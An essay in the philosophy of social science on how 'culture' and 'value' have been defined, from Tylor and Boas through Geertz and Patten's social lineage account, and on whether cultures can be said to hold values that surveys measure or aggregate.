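# Culture as an analytic category, and whether cultures have values that can be measured, compared or optimised

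## What "culture" and "value" have been taken to mean

In the social sciences, "culture" usually means what people think, feel and do because they share it with others, rather than because of their genes or their own invention. Brumann (2026), in the anthropology encyclopedia entry *Culture*, applies the word in this sense to humanity as a whole and to groups of any size, such as bakers, cyclists and the Japanese.

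Many people go further and speak of cultures as having values. They say that Japanese culture values harmony, or that American culture values independence. Psychologists measure such values with surveys and use the results to place countries on scales. Philosophers argue over whether one culture can be better than another. A few writers propose steering cultures towards better values, and some AI researchers want machines to learn "human values" from people who do not all hold the same ones. All of this depends on statements of the form "culture X values Y".

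The claim that culture X has certain values can be true or false only if three conditions are met. X must be a group or body of custom that one can tell apart from its neighbours. X must be able to have values, unless the claim is shorthand for something about X's members. And someone must be able to find out what the values are from evidence that could have come out differently. Anthropologists and sociologists have defined culture in many ways since the 1870s, and each definition makes some of these conditions easy to meet and others hard.

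### From one culture to many

The English anthropologist Edward B. Tylor opened *Primitive Culture* (1871) with a definition that most later scholars have responded to in proposing their own. He defined culture, or civilisation, as a "complex whole" of knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and any other abilities and habits people acquire by living in a society. Morals are just one item in this list, and Tylor did not suggest that they unify the rest.

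Tylor did not write of "cultures" either; Stocking, in *Franz Boas and the Culture Concept in Historical Perspective*, reports finding no plural anywhere in his work. Peoples had more culture or less of it, and Tylor arranged them in stages with Europe at the top. Part of the motive was generous. W. W. Norton's *How Has the Culture Concept Developed in Anthropology?* points out that Tylor and others wanted to combat the belief that many non-Europeans belonged to a different species. Critics have since called the ranking racist. The statement "culture X values Y" has no real use in this scheme, because all peoples are placed on a single scale and its values are those of whoever drew it up.

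The plural "cultures" is older than anthropology. Williams (1981), in *Culture*, credits it to the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, in a work of 1784–91. In American social science it became regular only around 1910, among the first students of Franz Boas, the German-born anthropologist who did most to discredit the idea that all societies progress through the same stages. Stocking found a small sign of the change in Boas's own writing. When Boas reused parts of an 1894 essay in a 1911 book, he replaced the "culture" of ancient peoples with "civilization", apparently to reserve "culture" for the ways of particular groups.

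Before 1900, "culture" meant art, science and refinement, which were supposed to free people from habit, but with Boas it came to mean the habits themselves. Boas argued that people of every race act on traditional patterns they absorb while growing up, and justify them afterwards with moral reasons. Researchers who ask a group about its values may therefore be hearing these later justifications. Speaking of cultures in the plural also changed how values fitted into the concept. Two later anthropologists, quoted by Stocking, wrote that culture in the older sense began from "an inherited hierarchy of values", whereas in the newer sense "every society through its culture seeks and in some measure finds values". This made it natural for anthropologists to write that "culture X values Y".

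### Patterns, cores and shared values

Boas's student Ruth Benedict argued most confidently that a culture could have a unifying pattern. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934) she contrasted the restraint of the Zuñi of New Mexico with the rivalry and display of the Kwakiutl on the Pacific Northwest coast, and treated each as the mark of a whole way of life. *Culture*, by Singer, Bidney and colleagues, describes her "configurations" as unconscious qualities that run through most spheres of some cultures and give them a distinctive slant. A value in this sense is a theme that recurs in marriage, ritual and trade, and a reader who grasps it can make sense of customs that look unrelated. The risk is that a researcher who has settled on a theme will tend to find it everywhere. Even the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who liked the idea and spoke of "patterns of patterns", applied it only to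 cultures that had achieved a unity of style.

By mid-century there were so many definitions that Kroeber and Clyde Kluckhohn, the two anthropologists whom Stocking quotes, wrote a book to sort them. According to Boroch's *A Formal Concept of Culture in the Classification of Alfred L. Kroeber*, they collected 164 definitions from about 300 works published since Tylor's. Their own 1952 summary describes culture as patterns of and for behaviour, which people acquire and pass on through symbols and also embody in artefacts. They identify the "essential core" of culture as traditional ideas "and especially their attached values".

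So values moved from an item in Tylor's list to the centre. Elsewhere in the review, which Singer and colleagues quote at length, Kroeber and Kluckhohn distinguish values from norms (standards of behaviour) and from the ideologies people use to justify their ways. They also call culture an abstract description of "trends toward uniformity" in what people say, do and make. It is hard to see how an abstract description could value anything. They did not claim to have solved this problem, and complained that anthropology had plenty of definitions and too little theory.

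The American sociologist Talcott Parsons used mainly values to explain why a society of people who each pursue their own ends does not fall apart. In *The Social System* (1951) he argued, roughly, that children absorb common standards of what is desirable, and so grow up wanting, more or less, what their roles in society will require of them. On this theory, "X values Y" has a fairly definite meaning: most members of X have made Y their own standard, and X's institutions reward them for living by it. That claim can be false even of a stable society, because, as critics of Parsons argued, a society may hold together through force, trade or habit while its members disagree about Y.

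In 1958 Parsons and Kroeber published a joint statement on how to divide the field, which Singer and colleagues call a nonaggression pact. Sociologists would study the social system and anthropologists would study culture, which came to mean mainly ideas, symbols and values. Many British anthropologists never accepted this division and went on studying kinship, politics and property under the name of social structure.

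### Geertz's wink

Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, also wanted a narrower concept of culture than Tylor's "complex whole", but did not want to locate culture inside people's heads. The argument starts with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes, one because he has a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without the rest of the company noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends and later, unsure of his talent, practises the parody at home in front of a mirror. The eyelid movement is the same in all four cases, and Ryle called a report of that movement alone a "thin description". A "thick description" says which of these things the boy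 is doing, which requires knowing the code.

Geertz took culture to be the socially established meanings that let people wink, insult one another or make a trade pact. He held that these meanings are public, because a boy cannot wink in a place where nothing counts as winking. He contrasted this view with that of the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who defined a society's culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably there. Geertz replied that knowing how to wink is different from winking, just as a Beethoven quartet is different from somebody's knowledge of how to play it.

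In a messier case from the field, Berber tribesmen in the highlands of Morocco robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen in 1912 and killed two of his visitors. Under the local trade pact, Cohen had a right to damages. He rode out with a friendly sheikh and some armed men, seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks came away with five hundred sheep. Everyone there understood this as a settlement. But when Cohen arrived at the French fort with a rebel tribe's sheep, the officers took him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep.

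An observer who had only counted sheep would have learned very little about what Berbers, Jews or Frenchmen valued. On this view, a value is part of the meaning of what people do, and one learns about it by interpreting particular episodes. Geertz held that culture is a context in which events make sense, not a power that causes them, so on his account a value is not a cause either. Saying "They arrange marriages because their culture values family" would then not explain the marriages, though it might begin to describe them.

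Geertz thought "verification" too strong a word for telling good interpretations from bad ones, and preferred "appraisal". He warned that coherence doesn't show an interpretation is right, since nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. This weakens the case for coherent portraits of cultures like Benedict's. But Geertz's approach relies on the judgement of skilled interpreters, who may disagree.

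### Culture as information

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson came to the subject from biology and ecology, and study cultural change with mathematical models adapted from population genetics. They define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people get from one another by teaching, imitation and similar means. Recipes, accents and the belief that one should obey one's parents all count as culture. Values have no special status in this definition and are included because people learn them from one another.

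On this approach, researchers study a population and the share of it that carries each belief or habit. The population need not have a clear boundary or a common theme, which removes much of the trouble with the first condition. Other species qualify too, as Brumann reports good evidence of social learning in apes, whales, songbirds and even insects. Researchers can also readily ask whether groups with some values outcompete groups with others. The approach is weak in defining its unit. Genes come in fairly definite pieces, but people borrow, blend and recombine ideas so easily that, as Brumann objects, it is hard to say what exactly varies and gets selected.

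### One custom, four objects of study

In a hypothetical town, 90 of the last 100 brides married a man their parents had picked, but 55 of the 100 would admit to a trusted friend that they would rather have chosen their own husband. Does the town's culture value arranged marriage?

A follower of Tylor would record the custom, along with the go-betweens, the dowry rules and the wedding songs. Ninety cases out of 100 are more than enough to establish it as a custom. They might record the brides' feelings about it separately.

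Parsons would look for a shared standard behind the custom, perhaps respect for parents or the continuity of the family. The 55 are a problem for this view but don't refute it, because a bride can wish she had chosen her husband and still believe that parents should choose.

For Geertz, one has to know what the 90 weddings meant in their town before calculating percentages. Suppose a young woman turns down two suitors and accepts the third. Her refusals may be defiance in one town but expected modesty in another, where accepting the first suitor would embarrass her family.

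Boyd and Richerson would ask what the brides learned and from whom, and what their daughters will learn. The custom will last if girls copy what their mothers did, but it may be rare in two generations if they copy what their mothers say they wish they had done.

The answers therefore include "yes", "perhaps", "what do you mean by it?" and "at the moment, at a certain rate". Two researchers could agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about whether its culture values arranged marriage, because one is studying a custom and the other is studying a standard, a code or a stream of information.

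### The researcher's category and the everyday word

All of these definitions treat culture as an analytic category, a concept that researchers use to sort and explain things. Such a category needs to be clear and useful, but it need not match how people describe themselves. Kroeber and Kluckhohn accepted Western culture, German culture, Swabian culture and the peasant culture of the Black Forest in 1900 as legitimate units, provided researchers defined them carefully. They thought that where to draw the line was largely a matter of convenience. Researchers can also draw it across national borders. Brumann, who is German, found that urban planners in Kyoto knew far more about German planning law than he did, and he counts professions like theirs as cultures too.

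Outside research, "culture" can mean opera and museums, or it can mean a people's way of life. In the second sense, it easily becomes a claim or an accusation. Politicians in Germany have argued for years over a *Leitkultur*, a "lead culture" that immigrants should adopt, and Brumann notes that the examples range from classical poetry to pretzels. Public discussion often treats a culture as a fixed package that dictates what its members do. People talk this way especially about minorities, while describing the majority as simply having opinions. Such talk can also help groups with little power, and Indigenous groups have pressed for recognition on the ground that they have a culture of their own. A person who tells a court "this is our culture" is asking for something. Researchers can study the request, but should not mistake it for a finding about what the group's members share.

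In the 1990s many anthropologists concluded that they could no longer separate their concept of culture from the everyday word. The historian William Sewell summarises the charge that talk about culture tends to stereotype the people it describes, make them exotic, and make their differences from white middle-class Westerners look natural. In *Theories of Culture Revisited*, Keesing suspected that anthropology had an interest in finding such differences, remarking that if radically different people did not exist, anthropology would have to invent them. The anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson pointed out that picturing the world as a mosaic of separate cultures had given ethnographers a bounded thing to describe and a set of cases to compare. If that picture is wrong, the comparisons are also in doubt.

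Abu-Lughod makes the best-known case for dropping the noun "culture" in *Escribir contra la cultura*, the Spanish translation of her 1991 English essay "Writing against Culture". The essay begins with two groups whom earlier reformers had left out, feminists and "halfies", her word for people of mixed national or cultural identity through migration, parentage or schooling abroad. A halfie who studies her father's people is neither quite an insider nor quite an outsider, so she does not fit the usual picture of a member of one culture describing another. Abu-Lughod proposed writing about particular people and how they deal with what others expect of them, without generalising from them to "the culture".

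Others kept the word. In a 1995 survey of the dispute, Robert Brightman argued that the critics were attacking a crude concept that the classic anthropologists had never held. Most Japanese greet each other differently from most Italians, as Brumann says, and without the word "culture" we would have no general name for that fact. The sceptics seem to have won in practice, since anthropologists now say "culture" less often and prefer words such as "lifeways" or "habitus". But anthropologists are still interested in what people share, and neighbouring disciplines never stopped using the term.

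The defenders have the better case about the word "culture", since people do share habits and we need a name for them. But they defended culture as an uneven spread of habits across a population, and it is awkward to say that such a spread "values" anything. They also did not settle how to draw a culture's boundaries without pretending that all its members are alike, a problem philosophers discuss as essentialism.

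### Value, norm, preference and value function

"Value" is simpler to define than "culture", but people confuse values with norms and preferences. A value is something that a person or group treats as important or worth pursuing across many situations. Kluckhohn defined it in 1951 as a conception of the desirable, which is more than what somebody happens to desire. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and wish she did not. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold by approving and disapproving. A preference is narrower than a value. It is a ranking of one option above another in a particular choice.

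A person can follow a norm without holding the value behind it. A bride in the imaginary town may accept her parents' choice of husband because the neighbours would otherwise shun the family. Someone who saw only the wedding could not tell whether she also holds the value.

A value function assigns each option a number, which is higher the better the option is by the holder's own values. Suppose the bride has three options and cares about two things, family harmony and choosing for herself. The table shows each option's score on both, from 0 to 10. She gives harmony a weight of 0.6 and choosing for herself a weight of 0.4. Her father cares about the same two things but weights them 0.9 and 0.1.

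| Option | Harmony | Own choice | Bride's total | Father's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marry the man her parents picked | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Marry her own choice, with their consent | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Marry her own choice, against their wishes | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The first total in the bride's column is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, and the others are calculated the same way. She narrowly prefers her own choice with consent, while her father prefers the man he picked. They hold the same values and agree on how each option scores, but they rank the options differently because they differ in how much of one value they would give up for another. A list of values, such as "Culture X values family and freedom", leaves out that information.

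The numbers also let us work out what someone would risk for their best option, which a ranking alone does not. Suppose the bride must either accept her parents' man now or hold out for her own, with an even chance that they consent or that she ends up marrying against their wishes. Holding out is worth 5.5, the average of 6.4 and 4.6, and accepting is worth 6.2, so she accepts. If accepting were instead worth 4, marrying her own choice with consent 10, and marrying against their wishes 0, her ranking would be the same, but she would hold out, because holding out would be worth 5.

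Each function so far describes one person. To write one for the household, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the father's numbers relative to the daughter's, and their shared values don't determine that.

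## How one culture is told apart from another and followed through change

Essentialism about cultures is the view that certain traits define a culture, and that all its members have those traits and nobody else does. Most philosophers and anthropologists who have looked at this view think it fails. If it worked, a list of what a culture's members believe and value would both distinguish that culture from others and describe its values.

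### Why a list of traits does not pick out a culture

Some things have defining traits. A bookshelf, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism*, must be able to hold books but can be any colour. *Rethinking Culture*, by the political theorist Alan Patten (2011), reviews several attempts to define cultures by such traits. They all face the same difficulty, because members of large groups disagree with one another and many of them agree with outsiders.

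The simplest way to tell cultures apart is to define each one by a set of beliefs and values that all its members hold and nobody else does. Such a set is very hard to find for any real group. Beliefs that nearly all Italians hold tend to be common elsewhere too, and many Italians reject the beliefs that are peculiar to Italy. The definition also implies that a culture ends when its members give up the beliefs that define it, so no culture could survive a change of mind about anything important.

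One repair is to require only a minimum number of beliefs from a longer list. Imagine two neighbouring towns and a list of ten beliefs. Each resident of Easton has a 70 per cent chance of holding any given belief, and each resident of Weston has a 50 per cent chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose holding one belief makes a person no more likely to hold another.

| Beliefs needed to count as a member | Share of Easton that qualifies | Share of Weston that qualifies |
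|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 5% |
| 6 of 10 | 85% | 38% |
| 4 of 10 | 99% | 83% |

A high threshold excludes most of Easton, and a low one includes most of Weston. Patten accepts that a lucky combination of list and threshold might sort people correctly in some cases, but he doubts that it would work generally.

His conclusion may be a little hasty. With a hundred beliefs and a threshold of sixty, about 99 per cent of people in Easton would qualify and only 3 per cent of people in Weston. Real beliefs are correlated, so a hundred of them would separate the towns less well, but we might still use a long questionnaire to guess fairly reliably where somebody lives. But whoever chose the beliefs and set the threshold already knew which people lived in which town. We can use the questionnaire to sort people into two groups that we have picked out in some other way, but not to explain why those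 are the groups to look for.

Another possible repair, based on Geertz's view that meanings are public, is to say that people share a culture when they live among the same public meanings, whatever they privately believe. This still doesn't settle where one culture ends and another begins, because people also dispute public meanings. In one town, a young woman's refusal of her first suitor may count as modesty among her aunts and as defiance among her cousins. If every such difference marks a cultural border, the aunts and the cousins belong to different cultures, and cultures will look nothing like the groups we usually call by that name. If one culture can contain both readings, we need some other reason for saying where it stops. Without one, we could just as well say that the whole world has a single culture with a great deal of disagreement in it.

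Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, has argued that people must share a background vocabulary, since otherwise they could not make sense of the practices around them. Patten replies that people need very little in common to understand each other. Strangers from distant parts of the world can improvise a conversation if the situation gives them enough clues to guess each other's meaning.

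### The dilemma of essentialism

Patten came to this problem through multiculturalism, here the view that states should recognise and accommodate minority cultures. Its defenders need to be able to say which cultures a country contains and whether they are surviving. Critics say that they can't, and Patten sets out the criticism as a "dilemma of essentialism". If multiculturalists think of a culture as a fixed set of shared traits, their picture is false, and policies based on it may oppress members who don't fit. If they think of cultures as fluid, overlapping and full of argument, their picture is more accurate, but they seem to have lost any means of counting cultures or noticing when one has disappeared.

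Many writers had accepted the more accurate picture without saying how to count cultures under it. Patten gives the example of James Tully, who opens a 1995 book by attacking the "billiard-ball" concept of culture and later writes about cultures and their continuity as if the attack had made no difference.

Kymlicka had gone further, by separating a culture's *character* from its *structure*. The character is the values, customs and institutions that prevail at a given time. The structure is the cultural community itself, which can persist while its character changes. He says Quebec's French-speaking culture, for example, survived the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, when the province's dominant values changed dramatically and the Catholic Church lost much of its authority. The distinction is plausible, but using it requires recognising a structure without looking at its character,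 and Kymlicka said little about how to do that. He called the definition of cultural communities a "vexed problem" but insisted that we know they exist. Patten proposed his social lineage account to fill this gap.

### Following a culture through change

Patten begins with change over time, arguing that a culture can continue an earlier one without being the same culture. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 plausibly both continued the French culture of 1600, but by 1800 they were clearly two cultures. Since they were not identical with each other, they could not both have been identical with the culture of 1600. Both halves of a divided amoeba continue the original in much the same way.

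One culture might count as a continuation of another if its own members chose the changes between them. This idea draws on a remark by Kymlicka, who thought it proper for members to change their culture's character by their own choices but objected when outsiders' choices put its survival at risk. Patten rejects the idea, citing the case of a man called Misael.

John Terborgh, a biologist who does research in the Peruvian Amazon, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2002 about Misael, a superb archer from the Machiguenga people. Terborgh met him in the small river port of Boca Manu and was surprised to find him still there six weeks later. Misael was doing odd jobs so that his two children could attend the town's school, which he thought was better than the missionary school in his village. He could not read, and swindlers and bigots targeted him in town. Terborgh expected the children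 to grow up speaking Spanish and merge into the town's mixed population. He concluded that a culture was being lost, although nobody had forced Misael to leave his village.

Terborgh explained the loss in terms of traits. He said the children would not hunt with bows, speak Machiguenga or think as their parents did, and would miss the rites built around ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink. Glenn Shepard and Douglas Yu objected in a 2003 letter to The New York Review of Books. They wrote that the Machiguenga had traded with the Incas, helped drive out the Spanish for most of a century, and survived enslavement by rubber traders. They now played soccer and used Vick's vapour rub alongside herbs. The ayahuasca recipe had reached their part of the forest only in the 1950s, just before Protestantism did. Terborgh replied that the earlier changes had been incremental, while this one was fundamental.

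Patten agrees with Terborgh that a culture was being lost but rejects his reason, because a culture might survive even a fundamental change in what its members think and do. He attributes the loss to a break in how the culture passes to newcomers. On his account, a culture continues to the extent that its existing members control the socialisation of a successor group, such as their children or immigrants. Socialisation here means every process that shapes people's beliefs and values, including family life, schools, work, the media and language itself. Existing members can lose this control because others take it, as when states put children into residential schools, or because they give it up, as Misael did.

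Members of a culture "control" an institution if they hold most of the positions of authority in it, or if most of the other participants have already had some upbringing in that culture elsewhere. The other participants matter because children shape one another. *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (Patten 2013), a follow-up article, gives the example of two children of diplomats posted abroad. If one attends the local public school and the other a school full of diplomats' children, the first is shaped more by the local culture, other things being equal. Control can therefore be a matter of degree. Outsiders ran the school in Misael's village, but his children's classmates there might all have been Machiguenga. In Boca Manu, most of their classmates and teachers would come from other backgrounds, as would most of their workmates and bosses later.

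On Patten's account, by contrast, French-speaking Quebec kept its culture through the Quiet Revolution. Its values changed enormously, but French-speaking Quebecers had brought up the generation that made the revolution, and that generation brought up the next one. Patten thinks his account also covers peoples who have largely given up their languages but stayed distinct, such as the Pueblo of the American Southwest and, in part, the Irish.

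The Quebec case is more complicated than Kymlicka and Patten suggest. *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership* (1991), a critical study of Kymlicka, notes that before 1960 French speakers inside and outside Quebec could plausibly count as one French-Canadian community, held together by language and the Church. After the provincial government took over the Church's leading role, those in Quebec came to see themselves as Québécois, and those elsewhere as Franco-Ontarians or Franco-Manitobans. It is therefore an open question whether today's groups belong to the same community as the French Canadians of the 1950s. The lineage account can treat this as another case of branching, in which several cultures continue one ancestor. But then "Quebec's culture survived" makes only the weaker claim that it has at least one descendant.

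### What makes a culture distinct

Patten also uses his account of continuity to explain what separates one culture from its neighbours at a given moment. On his view, people share a distinct culture to the extent that they have all undergone a set of formative conditions different from those that shaped other people. Their beliefs and practices make up the content of the culture at that moment, but the culture is theirs because they share the history of socialisation behind those beliefs.

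Patten compares this with the way many biologists define species. Individuals of one species vary, and different species share many traits, so most biologists define a species by descent, as a population that has bred in isolation from others, rather than by a list of traits. Patten replaces reproductive isolation with social and historical isolation. The comparison is also relevant to the argument about Misael. Terborgh had likened the end of the Machiguenga to the extinction of the dodo, and Shepard and Yu complained that he saw culture as a "static, species-like entity". But a species defined by descent isn't static, because it can change any of its traits over time and still be the same lineage.

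Descent in Patten's sense is social and need not match biological descent. In Iceland the two largely coincide, because most of the population can trace both its ancestry and its institutions to the same small group of Norse settlers. They diverge in the United States, where children of Somali immigrants who attend American schools and watch American television are joining a culture that other people's ancestors began.

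Patten doesn't require members of a culture to have identical upbringings, only that some significant set of institutions reaches roughly all of them and roughly nobody else. This is a reply to the sceptical objection that an upbringing is no more likely than a belief to be shared by all and only the members of a group. The test still relies on a threshold, but it is easier to defend than a threshold on beliefs. School systems, courts and broadcasters usually serve a definite population and work in a particular language, and several of them often cover the same people.

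The opposite worry is that the account finds far too many cultures. American counties have their own institutions, families bring up children in their own ways, and girls and boys often have different upbringings. Patten accepts some of this, and allows that the same person can be culturally Western, American, Californian and northern Californian. But he thinks many families mainly pass on influences from the wider society, so that a single process operates in millions of places. He also distinguishes separate institutions from common institutions that treat people differently. If the same schools and media teach girls and boys to expect different lives, the result is one culture with gender roles.

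Patten also says that a difference in upbringing has to be large enough to matter, and that how large depends on why we care about cultures. The number of cultures in a country therefore depends partly on what the person counting wants to know, as Kroeber and Kluckhohn had already thought. Two researchers with different purposes could reach different counts without either being wrong, so anyone who makes a claim about what "the culture" values has to say which count they are using.

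Booth (2013), in *Maîtres Chez Nous*, argues that the lineage account offers no real alternative to essentialism. As Patten reports the argument, one must already know what the enduring culture is before one can say that the people in control belong to it. Patten answers that the loss of a culture is the absence of any successor group that members have socialised. He is not describing a cause of the loss, which would require a separate account of what is lost. This reply alone doesn't quite remove the worry, since the definition still mentions "members". But Patten also says that a culture begins when some people come under influential conditions that do not affect outsiders. With that starting point, later members are those whom earlier members brought up, and we don't need a list of traits to identify them. In the same way, we can define a person's descendants as her children and the children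 of her descendants, without circularity.

Booth also asks whether a culture survives conquest. When Britain defeated the French at Quebec in 1759, the settlers lost control of their government, so their culture should count as lost. Patten thinks this gives too much weight to the state. The British made no wholehearted attempt to turn the settlers into English speakers, and French Canadians still controlled much of the family, religious and community life in which their children grew up.

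### Encompassing groups, dialogue and identity

The other main accounts of culture each explain something that Patten's treats only briefly. One describes a culture as an encompassing group that shapes most areas of its members' lives. Kymlicka's "societal culture" gives people meaningful ways of life in education, work, religion and leisure. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz stress how such a group influences its members' tastes and opportunities and offers them secure belonging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Culture* gives the example of Ultra-Orthodox Jewish culture, which affects what people study, how they marry, what they cook and how they dress. This account readily explains why people suffer when their group's schools and economy decay.

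Critics reply that members care about different parts of a culture and disagree about which parts are central, and that most people in a liberal society also belong to several other communities. Joseph Carens added that it is strange to call Quebec's culture the source of options such as Judaism and Islam, which Quebecers owe to other traditions. Patten suggests a narrower reading, in which a societal culture gives people the general skills they need to take up options from any source. A person who grows up in Quebec's French-language institutions can train as a plumber, practise a religion or go into politics without learning English. Someone who knew only the Italian-speaking institutions of the United States would have far fewer options. On this reading, the encompassing group is a special kind of lineage that equips people for nearly all of life in their society. The philosopher Matthew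 Festenstein, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also warns that critics sometimes misapply the charge of essentialism, because accounts like Kymlicka's need not assume that all members are alike.

Tully and Seyla Benhabib describe cultures as continuing conversations. For Tully, members constantly contest and renegotiate their culture, among themselves and with outsiders. Benhabib says that observers impose unity on a culture, whereas its members know it through stories whose details they dispute. This view fits the evidence of disagreement very well, and it explains how women can value a culture run mostly by men and work to reform it from inside. But it makes it hard to say who belongs, because some people hold firmly to a culture's traditions, others follow them only some of the time, and Tully's conversation includes outsiders. Benhabib accepts this consequence and says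 she does not believe that cultures can be picked out as discrete wholes. Her position is consistent, but anyone who takes it should be wary of saying that a particular culture values something.

The third rival account treats identity as primary. Margaret Moore points out that Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland were not fighting over how to interpret scripture, and that surveys found considerable overlap in the two communities' values. She thinks rival identities better explain the conflict. Identity also explains how somebody can feel Irish or Jewish while ignoring most of the customs.

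Patten replies that a person's identity need not match their culture. Someone may have had a thoroughly French-Canadian upbringing and feel nothing for French Canada. Conversely, Kwame Anthony Appiah has argued that many Americans identify strongly with ethnic groups that barely exist as separate cultures now. On the lineage account, it would also matter how far Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland grew up in separate schools, churches and neighbourhoods. To the extent that they did, they could have been two cultures with much the same values. Moore's surveys would then not be evidence against a cultural difference, though they would still show that a clash of values did not cause the fighting.

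### Who controls the upbringing

In *What Makes Culture Special?*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2017) agrees with Patten that cultures persist partly because some people have power over how others grow up, but she is uneasy about how he uses this idea. She describes a miner's son who goes to university and afterwards can't easily talk to his parents, who can't pass on their outlook to his children. She also describes a couple who move abroad for their children's education. The children go to school among people with other ideas about love and refuse to let their parents choose whom they marry. Like Misael, both sets of parents have lost control over the socialisation of the next generation, yet few people would ask the state to rescue the mining village's way of life or the custom of arranged marriage. Phillips suspects that Patten favours language groups, indigenous peoples and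 national minorities partly because they used to control their young so effectively, which she considers a poor ground for rights. She thinks that if Misael's loss is special, it is because of a history of dispossession and discrimination.

Patten has partial answers. His account does not imply that every culture is worth protecting, and he says some may be so oppressive that they have no value. In reply to Booth, he argues that even an authoritarian culture contains a language, a cuisine and everyday customs that need not be authoritarian, as well as members who resist. He thinks a liberal state can weaken the hold of those in charge and leave the rest alone. *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, his later reply to other critics, repeats that democratic freedoms should check the power of elites to manipulate people's attachments. It also warns that knowledge of historical injustice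 is likely to distort our intuitions about Misael, a point close to Phillips's explanation of why the case moves us.

Her criticism weakens control as a reason for rights more than it weakens control as a way of tracing a culture. The village's culture may have continued because a few old men decided how everyone there grew up. But the miner's son is also a problem for tracing cultures this way. If his village had its own institutions and its own way of speaking, it seems to qualify as a culture under Patten's definition. Patten can accept this, since he allows cultures of many sizes, but then his definition does not by itself single out the groups that multiculturalists have in mind.

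### When all the values change

On the lineage account, a culture could in principle replace all its values and still continue. In the imaginary town where parents chose most of the husbands, daughters might grow up to think the custom absurd, and within fifty years the townspeople might also replace their religion and their ideas about work and money. The culture would still have continued throughout if townspeople had brought up each generation. But if outsiders took the town's children away and successfully taught them every value their grandparents held, the chain would be broken on Patten's account.

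Many people will find both verdicts hard to accept. Terborgh presumably would, and so would a grandmother who watches her town abandon everything she cared about and hears that her culture is doing fine. Patten can reply that the values she cherishes are more likely to last where people with her upbringing raise the young than where strangers do, though this continuity doesn't guarantee that they will. A connection of about that strength seems to fit what happened in Quebec.

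If Patten's account is right, a common upbringing defines a culture, and its values do not. If prizing harmony were part of what made a culture Japanese, "Japanese culture values harmony" would be true by definition, and no survey could count against it. A researcher who identifies the group by its upbringing can find out what its members value, and can ask again thirty years later. Members will probably give different answers from one another, because the account leads us to expect that people with a common upbringing will respond to it in very different ways, from warm acceptance to open rebellion.

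## In what sense a culture could have values of its own

Members of one culture disagree about what matters, so "Japanese culture values harmony" can't mean that every Japanese person does. It may mean that most do. It may mean that schools, offices and courts push people towards harmony, whatever they privately think. It may also mean that some body that decides for all Japanese people has judged harmony to be valuable, or that growing up in Japan tends to make people care about it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

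### A summary of the members

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's attitudes was always indirect talk about its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls this an aggregate attitude and stresses that it depends on a rule for combining the members' answers. A majority vote, a mean and a median can each give a different result, and no further fact determines which one is the group's real attitude.

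A culture can have values in this sense, but only in the way that it has an average height. The evidence for them is whatever reveals the values of individuals, such as a survey. Any set of people can have values in this way, even everyone born in 1990, who need not do anything together or think of themselves as a group.

Researchers usually summarise a country by its average, which may not describe anyone who lives there. Imagine two towns where people rate excitement and security from 0 to 10. In one town, everybody gives both a 5. In the other, half the people give excitement a 9 and security a 1, and the other half do the reverse. Both towns average 5 on each value, but nobody in the second town gave a 5, and its residents disagree about which value matters more.

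In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020), Witte and colleagues raise a more technical version of this objection against the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes countries by average scores. Schwartz's own theory of individuals arranges ten values in a circle. People who put stimulation first should also rank its neighbour, hedonism, highly and put security near the bottom. Two people's value profiles may therefore be nearly opposite. Averaging people's scores treats the people like questions on a test that all measure the same thing, and psychologists accept such a test score only after checking that the questions correlate positively.

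Witte and colleagues propose counting types of people instead. They used European Social Survey answers from about 92,000 people in 30 countries, collected in 2012 and 2014. For each of the ten values, they worked out how somebody who put it first should rank the other nine. They then assigned each respondent to the type whose ranking fitted best, provided the correlation was at least 0.5. On this method, a country's values are the shares of its people who belong to each type. In Finland, 32 per cent belonged to the type that puts universalism (roughly, concern for all people and for nature) first, compared with 2 per cent in Lithuania. About 30 per cent of all respondents fitted no type, and this share ranged from 19 per cent in Sweden to 54 per cent in Israel.

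The objection to averages seems right, at least when someone takes the average to describe a typical member. Even in Finland, more than two thirds of people belonged to some other type or to none, and surveys generally find more variation within countries than between them. But sorting people into types also loses information, because it assigns each person to at most one type, and a different threshold would change how many people fit one. Witte and colleagues then rank the types within each country and reduce the rankings to two underlying profiles, so Finland is again a single point on a chart, and only the shares of people in each type show how far Finns disagree.

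### A pressure that members meet from outside

In 2014 Schwartz described culture as a latent construct, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from its manifestations. He locates it outside individuals, in the "press" of expectations that people meet because they live in a particular society, and does not think of a culture as an average person. Schools may reward pupils for memorising or for asking questions, and a legal system may encourage lawyers to find the truth or to win the case. An immigrant meets these expectations in her first week, long before she shares any local values.

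Schwartz sorts the expectations by three problems that every society must deal with. The first is how far people should act as individuals or as parts of a group, with answers ranging from autonomy to embeddedness. The second is how to get people to behave responsibly, either as equals or through a hierarchy. The third is whether to fit in with the natural and social world or to master it.

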